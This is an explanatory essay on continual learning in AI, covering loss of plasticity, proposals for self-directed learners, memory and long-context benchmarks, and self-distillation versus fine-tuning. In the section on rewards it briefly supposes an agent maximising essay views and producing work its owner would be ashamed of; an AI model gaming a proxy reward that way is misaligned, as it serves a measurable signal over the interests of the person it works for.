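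Sutton also disagrees here with those who want to add learning to a language model. He calls such models an amazing breakthrough in language, but puts language at only 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence. In his view they learned in an unnatural way, since nobody gives an animal the correct output to copy. People can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but not which muscles to move to say so. When Huang replied that people learn mathematics at school, Sutton dismissed schooling as a recent and tiny part of learning. Javed gave a more helpful answer, that an agent should learn from human culture because culture is part of its experience. But then it's hard to see why reading most of the internet first would be a bad way to start. Javed doesn't object to pretraining. His reason for starting again is technical, and concerns how a network's weights learn.

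### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Besides forgetting old material, a network that trains for a very long time can become worse at learning new material. It may do badly even after an amount of training that used to be enough. Researchers call this loss of plasticity.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, published the main demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, in *Nature* in August 2024. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell apart two of its 1,000 kinds of object, such as cats and houses, which gave about half a million possible tasks. For each pair, the network went through 1,200 training pictures 250 times and then had to sort 200 pictures it hadn't seen. It kept its weights for the next pair, except in the final layer, which the researchers reset. Later pairs were no harder than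 earlier ones, so a falling score would mean that the network was getting worse at learning.

On early tasks, the network sorted up to 88% of the new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler kind that only adds up weighted pixels, and at some settings it did worse. The team averaged the results over 30 runs and found the same pattern with many other networks and training methods.

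They found that many units in similar networks had become dormant, giving almost no output for any picture, while others had become nearly identical. A new network starts with random weights, whose variety helps it learn, but it loses this variety over long training.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting some back. The ordinary algorithm adjusts the weights as usual, while a second step tracks how useful each unit is. The usefulness $u$ of a unit is a running average:

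$$u \leftarrow 0.99\,u + 0.01\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's current output and the $w_k$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit gets a low score if it has little output or if the next layer barely uses that output. Every so often the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does, and it protects the new unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

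Continual backpropagation prevented the decline on ImageNet, and it also worked in two harder settings. In the first, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, always training on all the kinds so far. The ordinary network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100, and continual backpropagation removed this gap. In the second, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk by RL. Under the standard algorithm, it improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed. By 20 million steps it was failing every attempt, though its surroundings had not changed. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, it kept improving for all 50 million steps.

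It is much less clear how badly the problem would affect a large language model. The team tested small networks, noting that a single training run of a language model costs millions of dollars and a systematic study would need thousands of runs. In a further test on scrambled images of digits, networks with more units lost less of their ability to learn, though even the largest lost some. The penalty on large weights alone prevented the decline on ImageNet, at least over 5,000 tasks, so a developer may not need a new algorithm. But the network that learned 100 kinds of object already had such a penalty and still fell behind.

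Later work has produced several explanations for the loss of plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites some studies that attribute it to dormant units and others that attribute it to the curvature of the error surface, meaning how sharply the error bends as the weights change. Without an agreed cause, nobody can confidently extrapolate from a simulated ant that learns to walk to a model that drafts letters for ten years.

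### Is forgetting curable?

In the Sequoia interview Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His cure has two parts, and one of them is the continual supply of new units. The other is a separate learning speed for every weight. The ordinary update for a weight $w_i$ is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

where $L$ is the error on the new example and $\alpha$, the step size, is typically one number for the whole network. Sutton would give each weight its own $\alpha_i$. In the old experiment with addition sums, the weights that stored the "ones" could then have had tiny step sizes, and training on the "twos" would have left them almost untouched. The difficulty is to know which weights to protect. Sutton wants the network to learn this too, by checking as it goes whether a larger or smaller step would have helped with later examples. In his outline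 of the whole design, a talk called *The Oak Architecture*, every component of the agent learns continually in this way.

This is why Javed thinks developers can't add these algorithms to an existing language model. The model's weights have no history of step sizes, so it has never learned how to learn, and developers would have to train a new model from the start.

There is little evidence that the proposed remedy works. The plasticity experiments did not test forgetting. The network that learned 100 kinds of object kept training on the old ones so that the researchers could study plasticity alone, and nobody tested whether the ImageNet network could still tell cats from houses. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) tackles both problems together, but Sutton described the combined method as something he hopes to build in the next couple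 of years. The method also has a drawback. The tiny step size that protects true lessons also protects those that have become false, such as the dental practice's closure on Wednesdays, so the network must predict which lessons will last.

Oak Lab's long-term goal, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*, is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, without storing or replaying old data. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current hardware, since just holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more power. Sutton replies that computing normally improves by a factor of 100 in ten years, so Oak Lab only needs to manage it with 2,000 watts today. Javed said he thought the right algorithm would already do even better than that.

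### Watching, acting and switching between them

Yann LeCun, another Turing Award winner, is often grouped with Sutton as a critic of language models, but he and two colleagues propose a different kind of learner from Sutton's. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that today's models don't learn by themselves at all. Engineers choose the data, decide when to switch from imitation to RL, and check whether the training worked. A toddler with a new toy does all of this by herself, choosing when to watch another child, try things at random, follow an instruction or stop to think.

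They call learning by watching System A. It includes both pretraining on text and how infants come to specialise in the faces around them. Infants can tell monkey faces apart at six months but no longer can by nine months. System A works well at large scale, but it can't choose its own data and has trouble distinguishing cause from coincidence. System B is learning by acting, as when a child learns to walk. It can find new solutions, but it needs many attempts and a clearly specified reward.

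Learning by watching and learning by acting can help each other. Watching gives a learner a model of the world, so it doesn't have to try everything, and acting lets it seek out the examples it most needs. The new element is System M, a controller that selects which kind of learning to do from moment to moment. It monitors signals such as surprise and uncertainty, and opens or closes the connections between the two learning systems and a store of past episodes. During sleep, the brain shuts off the senses and replays old experience, and System M would do something similar.

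System M would not learn during the agent's lifetime. Dupoux and colleagues want something like evolution to design it. A set of parameters $\phi$, playing the role of genes, specifies the newborn agent, including its System M. The agent learns throughout its life, and an outer search uses its lifetime performance to look for a better $\phi$. Each lifetime therefore yields one data point, and the search needs millions of lifetimes. They acknowledge that this demands enormous computing power and simulated worlds that are realistic and much faster than real time. They think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

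Sutton would probably find this hard to accept, because the big world hypothesis implies that any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. The two camps agree on what current models lack but disagree on whether models can acquire it in a simulator. They also disagree on timing, since Silver and Sutton called the transition they forecast "imminent".

### Games come with their rules

The great successes of learning from experience all came in settings where the system could make as many attempts as it needed, which is unusual. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because the rules of chess fit into a short program. AlphaProof had a checker that accepts or rejects a proof with certainty. These settings were grindable in Patel's sense.

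A health assistant would get feedback much more slowly. If it takes a month to see whether a piece of advice lowered someone's resting heart rate, one user provides 12 results a year. At that rate, matching AlphaProof's hundred million proofs would take more than eight million years. The assistant should need far fewer results, but each one is also harder to interpret because colds, holidays and a bad week at work affect heart rate too. Combining results from many users would help, but Javed dislikes that solution because he wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other people.

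Silver and Sutton acknowledge this gap. They write that earlier RL agents never moved from simulators to reality, and they accept that physical experiments can't be sped up. They expect agents that can use computers, together with better RL methods, to close the gap. Sutton went further in 2026, saying that games and mathematics work because people already know the rules, and that no system had learned a model of its world and then planned with it. The second claim is too strong, since MuZero, which Dupoux and colleagues cite, learned its own model of Go and planned with it at a superhuman level. Javed's narrower claim, that no system has done this with abstractions it invented for itself, is easier to defend. MuZero could also replay its games endlessly, so it doesn't show that the method works where mistakes have serious consequences.

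### What would count as a good result?

Silver and Sutton say the world is full of signals that could serve as rewards, such as profit, exam results, error rates, energy use and even likes. Some signals match the agent's goal very well. For example, an agent looking for a stronger material can measure the strength of each sample, and an agent teaching a language can see the student's exam result.

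Other examples are much weaker. In one, an agent working on global warming could use carbon dioxide levels as its reward, but everyone on Earth affects those levels, so the agent would learn almost nothing about whether its own work had helped. A lawyer's contract might not be tested until a dispute six years later, or might never be tested. Views of Patel's podcast essays are easy to measure, but an agent that maximised them might produce something he would be ashamed to publish.

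Their adjustable reward function is meant for such cases. Patel could say he was unhappy, and the function would change. But he would still have to do the difficult part, much as he does now, and the agent could improve only as fast as he could tell good essays from bad. This is better than prejudgement when consequences show up quickly, but nearly the same when they don't. Relatedly, Dupoux and colleagues say that well-specified rewards are rarely available outside artificial settings.

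### Why language models went further than expected

Sutton admits that the success of neural networks with language was "totally unanticipated". There has also been no general slowdown, which a reader might have expected from the 2025 claim that progress from human data was slowing. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that making models bigger will stop working soon.

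Part of the explanation suggests that Silver and Sutton were right about trial and error. Developers supplemented imitation with RL using verifiable rewards, and the 2025 paper had already cited early work of this kind as a sign that the era of experience might be starting. Models then improved quickly at mathematics and programming, where they can practise repeatedly on problems with checkable answers.

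Sutton's stronger view, that the language model is the wrong foundation, has held up less well. The same RL methods had existed for years without producing a general assistant, and they began to do so when developers applied them to models trained on an enormous amount of text. Text contains the results of many people's experience, including their experiments, so a model that learns from it doesn't have to start with the animism of 5,000 years ago. Sutton maintained in June 2026 that generative AI can't evaluate its own outputs and therefore can't make real discoveries. That is hard to reconcile with the open problem that Claude solved for Donald Knuth three months earlier, though Sutton could reply that a mathematician was there to recognise the answer.

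Javed has an explanation for why his approach has produced few results so far. He says the large companies are in a local minimum, because any move towards algorithms that learn continually will make their products worse before it makes them better. In his view they can't accept that, while a small laboratory can. He may be right, but for the first few years a promising method and a mistaken one could produce equally disappointing results.

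## The view that notes and longer context will be enough

Javed complains that the large AI companies keep refining products that can't learn. Defenders of the present approach answer that these products already learn well enough. They expect a model with frozen weights to do most jobs if its training is broad and it can read, at the start of each task, whatever a new employee would need months to pick up.

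### Train once, then read

Patel states the argument well in his June 2026 essay before disputing it. The argument is that a model's enormous need for examples matters little, because the company spreads the cost of training over billions of sessions. The important thing is how quickly the model learns within a session, and more RL keeps improving this. Employers often say that new staff aren't net productive for their first six months. If the context could hold six months of experience, nobody would need to move it into the weights.

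Dario Amodei defended this view when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He places a model's training somewhere between evolution and a person's education, and says it gives the model more knowledge than any one person has, on everything from samurai to electronics. Learning in context, he says, is like a human's learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens would take him days or weeks to read. He thinks training and in-context learning together may be enough to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", and will at least get most of the way there. As a hedge, Anthropic also works on models that keep learning.

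Amodei's best evidence is coding. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write code themselves, and he said that users of Claude Code rarely complain that it doesn't know their codebase. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase is itself a written memory, and few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view, reasoning that if a model can read the codebase and then do the work, it has learned in one session what takes a new engineer six months.

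Patel also cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on projects they knew well, felt faster with AI help but got about 20% less done. A person's accumulated knowledge should matter most in that setting, so the result counts against Amodei's view, though the models tested are now old. Amodei answered that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, a claim outsiders can't check.

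Much of the disagreement between Patel and Amodei is about how much of a job's knowledge is recorded. Patel asked about his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes. Amodei imagined a model that reads the past interviews, the history of edits and what viewers wrote online, and then asks the staff questions.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz had already proposed simple fixes for Patel's complaints. If a model writes good paragraphs only after it has seen four of Patel's corrections, he can save a set of corrected drafts and load them at the start of every session. If a summary omits the reason for an optimisation, the assistant can write the reason in a code comment, as human programmers do. Mowshowitz also thinks the saxophone analogy understates what a user can do, because the user can send the same student back in the same state any number of times, with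 a library to consult and the means to build tools. He says he could get a robot to play the saxophone that way. But the skill would then be in the robot's program rather than in the model, which would still be reading about how to play.

Nathan Lambert goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks today's systems already amount to AGI, so he asks only whether the lack of continual learning slows progress, and he says it doesn't. He expects researchers to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks that work will produce a new type of AI, separate from the effort to build ever more powerful language models. He calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people can't resist.

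Ryan Greenblatt's reply, which Mowshowitz reprints, is more cautious. Greenblatt agrees that learning on the job is very useful, and he guesses that better continual learning will come mainly from building on in-context learning. He also says that most tasks run into some other limit first. As those limits recede, though, a lack of learning could become the main one.

### How a frozen model remembers

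A language model processes text in layers. In each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Roughly, the key marks what kind of information the token offers, and the value holds that information. When the model is working out its next token, it computes a third list, the query $q$, compares it with the key $k_i$ of every earlier token, and mixes their values $v_i$ according to how well the keys match:

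$$\text{result} = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the lists. If the dental receptionist has typed that the practice closes on Wednesdays, a later question about Wednesday produces a query that matches the keys from her sentence, and the closure affects the answer. The software stores the keys and values in what engineers call the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This cache is the model's working memory, and it grows with every token.

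When the context is nearly full, the software usually has the model write a summary and start again from it, which is how Patel's assistant lost the reason for its optimisation. The model has to guess which details will matter later. According to Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for other firms, everyone knows this is a poor solution, but a better one has been surprisingly hard to find.

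Notes avoid some of this loss because the model writes and revises them as it works. Once there are too many to load, the software retrieves only a few. It typically converts each note and the current request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then loads the notes whose numbers are closest to the request's. This works well when the request resembles the note, but it can fail when a user asks for an appointment "in the middle of the week" and the relevant note is filed under staff rotas.

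A skill library stores procedures instead of facts. Each skill is about a page of instructions, sometimes with a program attached, that the model reads when a task needs it. The model can also write skills itself. *From Context to Skills* (2026) describes a method for learning from long documents in which AI agents set one another tasks about a document, five per round for five rounds, and turn what they learn into written skills.

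### Thirty-five million to one

Patel doubts that the working memory can grow enough to hold a career, and he supports this with some arithmetic about Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 80 layers. In each layer, a token leaves a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each, and each number takes 2 bytes:

$$80 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes} \approx 320\ \text{KB per token}$$

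The model's long-term memory is its 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, which it acquired by training on 15 trillion tokens:

$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times 16\ \text{bits}}{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}} \approx 0.075\ \text{bits per token}$$

320 KB is about 2.6 million bits, so a token takes up about 35 million times as much space in the working memory as the weights have for each token of training text.

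By this calculation, a long context takes a lot of memory. A million tokens would fill about 330 GB, more than twice the space the model takes. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate working memory. Patel's estimate of what people hear and read uses 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, six months of work (about a thousand hours) comes to about 2 million words, or roughly 2.7 million tokens, and would need nearly 900 GB. That is a lot of memory for a system replacing one employee, but not absurd. Keeping video of those hours as well, at Patel's figure of a million tokens an hour, would take about 330 TB.

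But the ratio overstates how much more a model learns from a token in its context, which is not 35 million times as much. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any of them. The software could recompute the rest of the 2.6 million bits from the text and the weights, and it keeps them in the cache to save time. The text itself takes only a few bytes per token on disk. The figure for the weights, in contrast, understates what a model learns from training, because training text repeats itself a great deal. A model that has read thousands of times that Paris is the capital of France needs to store it only once.

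Engineers can also shrink the working memory. Llama 3 lets groups of eight attention heads, which are parallel copies of the lookup, share one set of keys and values. Without this, each token would take about 2.6 MB instead of 320 KB. Storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the 320 KB to 80 KB. Compaction methods replace many entries with fewer, and software can move idle caches to cheaper memory. Sparse attention, in which each new token consults only some of the earlier ones, mainly saves computation. Amodei calls long context an engineering problem for these reasons, and Patel himself doubts that architecture is the bottleneck. If these techniques together cut memory by a factor of 100, the video of those six months would fit in a little over 3 TB.

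Patel's other objection would still stand. He thinks people learn by discarding most of the detail and keeping the right intuitions, and he mentions people with near-perfect recall who struggle with abstractions and metaphors. Such rare cases are weak evidence about a model whose weights already hold plenty of abstractions, but they raise the testable question of whether a model with everything in its context works out what it should learn from it.

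### Learning new rules from a text

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models use new information given to them in context. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing things that no model could already know, such as the laws of a fictional country or the syntax of an invented programming language, and set 1,899 tasks based on them. Each task had an average of 16.6 yes-or-no requirements, and a model solved the task only if its answer met all of them. Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

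These scores make the models look worse than they are, since a model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. The differences between types of task are more informative. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required applying written regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. On tasks where the model had to work out the underlying pattern for itself from experimental data or a simulated environment, the average fell to 11.8%.

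All the models also did worse as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined the most, by over 20% between the shortest and longest inputs. If Amodei is right that such declines come from training at shorter lengths, developers could fix them at some cost. But more than half of each model's failures involved ignoring something in the context, and 60% or more involved misapplying something in it. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score by only 2.5 points.

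Those were models from late 2025. *Ask Before You Answer* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested four newer ones on CL-bench Life, a companion set of 405 tasks based on group chats, activity logs and document histories. GPT-6-Luna, Grok 4.7, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 solved 14.6% on average, compared with 13.8% for ten earlier models when the benchmark came out. The comparison is loose, since the four include nothing from Anthropic or Google, but it gives no sign that learning from context improves quickly with each release.

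In one task, a user pastes in fifty chess games and mentions that they aren't comfortable with chess notation. Two turns later they ask which moves they should have played, and all four models answer in chess notation, even though the remark is still in the context. Across the benchmark, the models met 81% of the requirements whose wording mostly appeared in the final request, but only 67% of the others. Qi and colleagues raised the average score to 21.0% by having the model, before answering, list what the user needed and what it had to look up. On GPT-6-Luna, where they tested each step separately, almost 90% of the improvement came from the steps before the model checked its answer.

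*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) gives similar evidence for the original CL-bench. It found that 95.5% of the requirements examined could be traced to something in the task or its context, yet twelve published methods for handling context gave limited gains over giving the model the full context. A longer context window won't help a model that fails to use information already in its context.

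Even so, such models may not need to change their weights on the job. Dou and colleagues suggest training models on documents full of unfamiliar facts, so that they have to rely on what they read. If that worked, the developer could do it once, before release, and every later session would benefit with the weights still frozen.

### Getting better with practice

Employees also improve by repeating similar work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures something different from Dou's similarly named test. It gives agents sequences of related tasks in six fields. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with unhelpful table names, where prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. An agent that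 learns the layout should need fewer queries over time. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

They ran each system twice, once with its memory and once with the memory wiped after every question. If $\bar r$ is the average score, the gain from memory is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{memory}} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{wiped}}}$$

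An agent that saves 20% of its queries without memory and 40% with it has a gain of 25%, because memory closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The best system in the test had a gain of about 25%.

| Kind of memory | Model | Share of possible gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, which summarises when full | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
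| Retrieval of the ten most relevant memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Playbook that grows after each task (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for the notepad and the playbook, but retrieval did as well as plain context on the same model. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 with its whole history was about 9 points either way.

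The averages also hide large differences between fields. Claude Code captured 65.1% of the possible gain in forecasting sales and 43.6% in the database task. The top-ranked system gained almost nothing from memory in epidemiology, poker or work on a codebase. The codebase result could mean that an agent can find what it needs by rereading the code, which would fit Amodei's argument, or that the agent failed to learn anything reusable.

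In the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) described two of the mistakes. In the sales task, a model lowered its forecast after learning it was too high. When it learned the new forecast was too low, it went straight back to the first one, as though it had forgotten the earlier correction. In the epidemiology task, an agent with a notepad dismissed some definitions as belonging to a different study, although they applied to the one it was working on.

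The benchmark's sequences run to only tens of tasks, which favours plain context. Real work eventually exceeds the context window, and an agent must then compress what it knows. *Context Language Models* (2026) describes agents that decide when and how to edit their own context. In a test on ten software tasks with a limit of 128,000 tokens, results kept improving for all twelve hours under three methods of managing context, but stopped improving within two hours under the standard set-up. The test used a single model of 27 billion weights, with three runs. Elsewhere in the paper, self-editing helped this model more than one a third of its size, which fits Lambert's expectation that such memory will improve as the models do.

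Asawa and colleagues found that current memory captures only about a quarter of the possible gain. They did not test any system that updates its weights, so their results do not show that weight updates would capture the rest. Asawa favours weight updates, and he suspects that researchers keep trying to patch finished models because they have already invested so much in building them that way.

### What the memory features of 2026 promise

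Companies' own figures look better, partly because they measure something easier. *Context-Bench*, a leaderboard from Letta, a firm that sells memory software, tests whether agents can find information in files and reason about it. In February 2026 the best models scored 83%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77%, against 59% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and cost half as much to run. Agents are therefore getting better at using stored information, but the test doesn't measure whether they store the right information.

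The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning*, which predicts that notes and memory files will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, describes a related improvement. Older models tended to bring up their notes where they didn't belong. Given a stray note about an apple, Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5 always found a way to mention it. This is one user's experience, but the chess task tested the same skill of judging when a piece of information matters.

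Meta released its model Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026. According to The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026), the model has an "active memory", and Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI division, said it can carry information across "days, weeks, months" so that users don't have to repeat themselves. The article gives no measurement of this and treats Meta's claims as not yet independently tested. Even if Wang is right, remembering what a user said months ago is a smaller achievement than getting better at the user's job.

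### What survives being written down

Notes preserve facts, rules and reasons well. An agent can quickly read a note about a database's layout, a firm's refund policy or the purpose of an odd piece of code, and a person can correct the note when it becomes wrong. Much office knowledge is of this kind, and more would be if companies recorded more of what they do. The main weakness is that the model must recognize when a rule applies. Better reading comprehension could fix that without changing the model's weights after release.

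Notes and longer context preserve only part of the knowledge that people show in their choices but never state, such as Patel's taste in essays or the receptionist's sense of which complaints can't wait. A file of the receptionist's past decisions would help, because models pick up styles and patterns from examples. But it may not help much if the pattern is subtle, since models in the tests did worst when they had to work out an unstated rule from a large amount of data.

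Some knowledge may be impossible to write down. *Why We Need Continual Learning*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that some researchers believe context is enough when the answer already exists somewhere in the world, but that models must update their weights to make real discoveries, to compete against an adversary, and to learn things too tacit to put into words. The claim about discovery looks doubtful, since Claude solved Donald Knuth's open problem with its weights frozen. The claim about tacit knowledge is stronger. The receptionist may hear in a caller's voice that he is more frightened than he admits. She can write "listen for frightened callers", but the note is useful only to someone who can already hear fear. Likewise, a model can use notes to decide which of its abilities to apply, but it can't gain from them an ability that its training left out.

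The argument for frozen models is therefore strongest if broad training leaves out very little, as Amodei and Lambert expect. Jobs would then differ mainly in their facts and preferences, which a model could read. Video editing would be a good test, because the edit history that Amodei would give the model shows every cut Patel's editors made and which ones he reversed, but seldom the reasons.

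## Ways to write experience back into the weights

If notes can't give a model an ability that its training left out, someone has to change its weights. Changing them is much harder on rung 4 than before release, because the model has to keep learning from the sparse, messy record of one job without losing what it learned earlier.

### Why training on the transcript fails

The simplest method is to save the text of a session and fine-tune the model on it overnight. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

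$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the transcript, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that token. The loss is largest for tokens that nobody could have predicted, such as a caller's surname, so the training spends much of its effort on memorising them. Patel says this makes no sense as a target, since nobody gets better at a job by memorising a transcript of each day.

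Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They collected about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters that happened in 2025, after their 7-billion-weight model's training data ended. After training directly on the articles, the model answered only 9% of questions about them fully correctly, and 7% of indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year. The team then had GPT-5 write questions and answers about the articles, producing about five times as much text. After fine-tuning on these, the model scored 80% on both kinds of question. Plain fine-tuning can therefore store facts if someone first turns the text into questions and answers.

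It also damages other skills. When the team fine-tuned the same model on chemistry answers that GPT-4o had written, its chemistry score rose from 32.1% to 66.2%. But its average on six older tests, which cover skills such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, fell from 65.5% to 53.4%, and its score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 35.3%.

Part of the trouble is that somebody else wrote the answers, so the model has to learn unfamiliar wording and habits along with the chemistry. Terse examples are especially bad for a model that has learned to reason at length. Fine-tuning one such model on medical questions whose answers didn't spell out the reasoning made its replies about 30% shorter and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%.

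Uemura and Suzuki (2026), in *Learning without Overwriting*, explain mathematically how fine-tuning can cause forgetting. They treat reasoning as a route through a network of states. Most steps are trivial, like rewording an equation, and a few are difficult steps from one cluster of similar states to another. Fine-tuning on a complete route changes the model's choices at every state along it, including trivial choices that other tasks also use. Training with hints that name only the difficult steps changes the model's choices only where those steps begin. They prove that training with such hints can add new tasks without forgetting, while fine-tuning can overwrite old ones.

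The proof assumes that similar tasks never require conflicting answers at a difficult step. That is plausible for mathematics, but the assumption would fail for two shops with opposite refund policies.

### On-policy self-distillation

A model usually does a job better with the relevant information in its context. On-policy self-distillation trains the model to behave the same way without that information. Researchers call the model without the information the student and the model with it the teacher, although both are the same network. "On-policy" means that the student trains on answers it wrote itself.

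For each question, the training software goes through three steps:

1. The student answers the question $x$ without the context $c$, which could be an expert's answer or everything the model saw during a week's work.
2. The teacher receives $x$, $c$ and the student's answer. It writes nothing. At each position in the answer it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the extra information.
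3. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. It leaves the teacher alone during this step.

The loss that Shenfeld and colleagues use is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid y_{<t},x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid y_{<t},x)}{\pi(v\mid y_{<t},x,c)}\right]$$

Here $y$ is the student's answer, $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities and $\pi$ the teacher's. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions at one position are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree.

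Suppose a patient asks the dental practice's model for Wednesday at ten, while the practice is closed on Wednesdays. Imagine that the reply can begin with only two words, "Unfortunately" or "Certainly". The student hasn't heard about the closure and gives "Unfortunately" a probability of 0.2. The teacher, with the receptionist's correction in its context, gives it 0.9. The divergence is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.9}+0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.1}\approx -0.30+1.66=1.36\ \text{nats}$$

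A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Training raises the student's probability from 0.2. The loss would be 0.51 nats at 0.5 and zero at 0.9. The student and teacher probably agree about most other words in the reply, such as "we are", so those words barely change the weights. The surname that dominated the transcript loss has no special importance here either, because the student never has to reproduce the transcript.

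Patel gives two reasons for preferring this to RL with verifiable rewards. First, nobody has to supply a reward, which matters for jobs whose results arrive late or never. Second, the student gets a correction at every token, whereas RL gives one score for a whole attempt. But he says that if the student begins with "Certainly", the rest of its reply builds on a mistake the teacher would not have made, and the teacher's scores for those later words aren't much use. One possible fix is to have the teacher rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards.

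A more basic limit of self-distillation is that the teacher can pass on only what the model learns from its context. In the tests of learning from context described earlier, models often ignored information in their context, such as a user's remark that they weren't comfortable with chess notation. A teacher that overlooks the remark will still use chess notation, and the student won't learn to avoid it.

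### What self-distillation kept and lost

Shenfeld and colleagues first checked that the teacher was worth copying. On a test of choosing the right software tool, their 7-billion-weight model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when it could see an expert's answer. With the expert's answer in view, the model's answers also stayed closer to the original model's, diverging by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the expert answers.

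They then trained the model on each of three skills separately. Before training, its average on the six older tests was 65.5%.

| New skill | Score before | After fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older tests after fine-tuning | Older tests after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Choosing software tools | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
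| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

Self-distillation did better on both counts for every skill. The team also compared it with two improved forms of fine-tuning. One of them repairs the model afterwards by training it to imitate its original version on general questions. This recovered part of the lost ability, but after chemistry training the model still averaged only 60.2% on the older tests.

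In a harder test, a single model learned the three skills one after another. With fine-tuning, its score on each skill dropped as soon as it began the next, but self-distillation let it learn each new skill and keep the earlier ones. This is the best evidence that a language model can accumulate skills in its weights without replaying old material, though it comes from a sequence of only three.

On the articles about natural disasters, the self-distilled model got 89% of the answers fully right and 98% on the indirect questions. A frozen model that Shenfeld and colleagues gave the correct article with each question did slightly better, with 91% and 100%. For a few hundred thousand tokens of facts, a good search over a folder is therefore at least as accurate as training them into the weights, and much easier to correct. Any advantage of updating the weights would have to come from skills,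 or from more material than can be searched well.

The 89% score also depended on showing the teacher a worked answer to each question along with the article. When the teacher saw only the article, the score fell to 75%, below the 80% from plain fine-tuning on questions and answers. A record of someone's working week is more like the article than the worked answers. Shenfeld and colleagues list noisy demonstrations and users' conversations as future work.

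Bigger models gained more from self-distillation. A 3-billion-weight model learned less from it than from fine-tuning, because it wasn't good enough at using the examples in its context. At 7 billion weights self-distillation was ahead by 4 points, and at 14 billion by 7. If the trend continues, the method should work better on the largest models than it did in these experiments.

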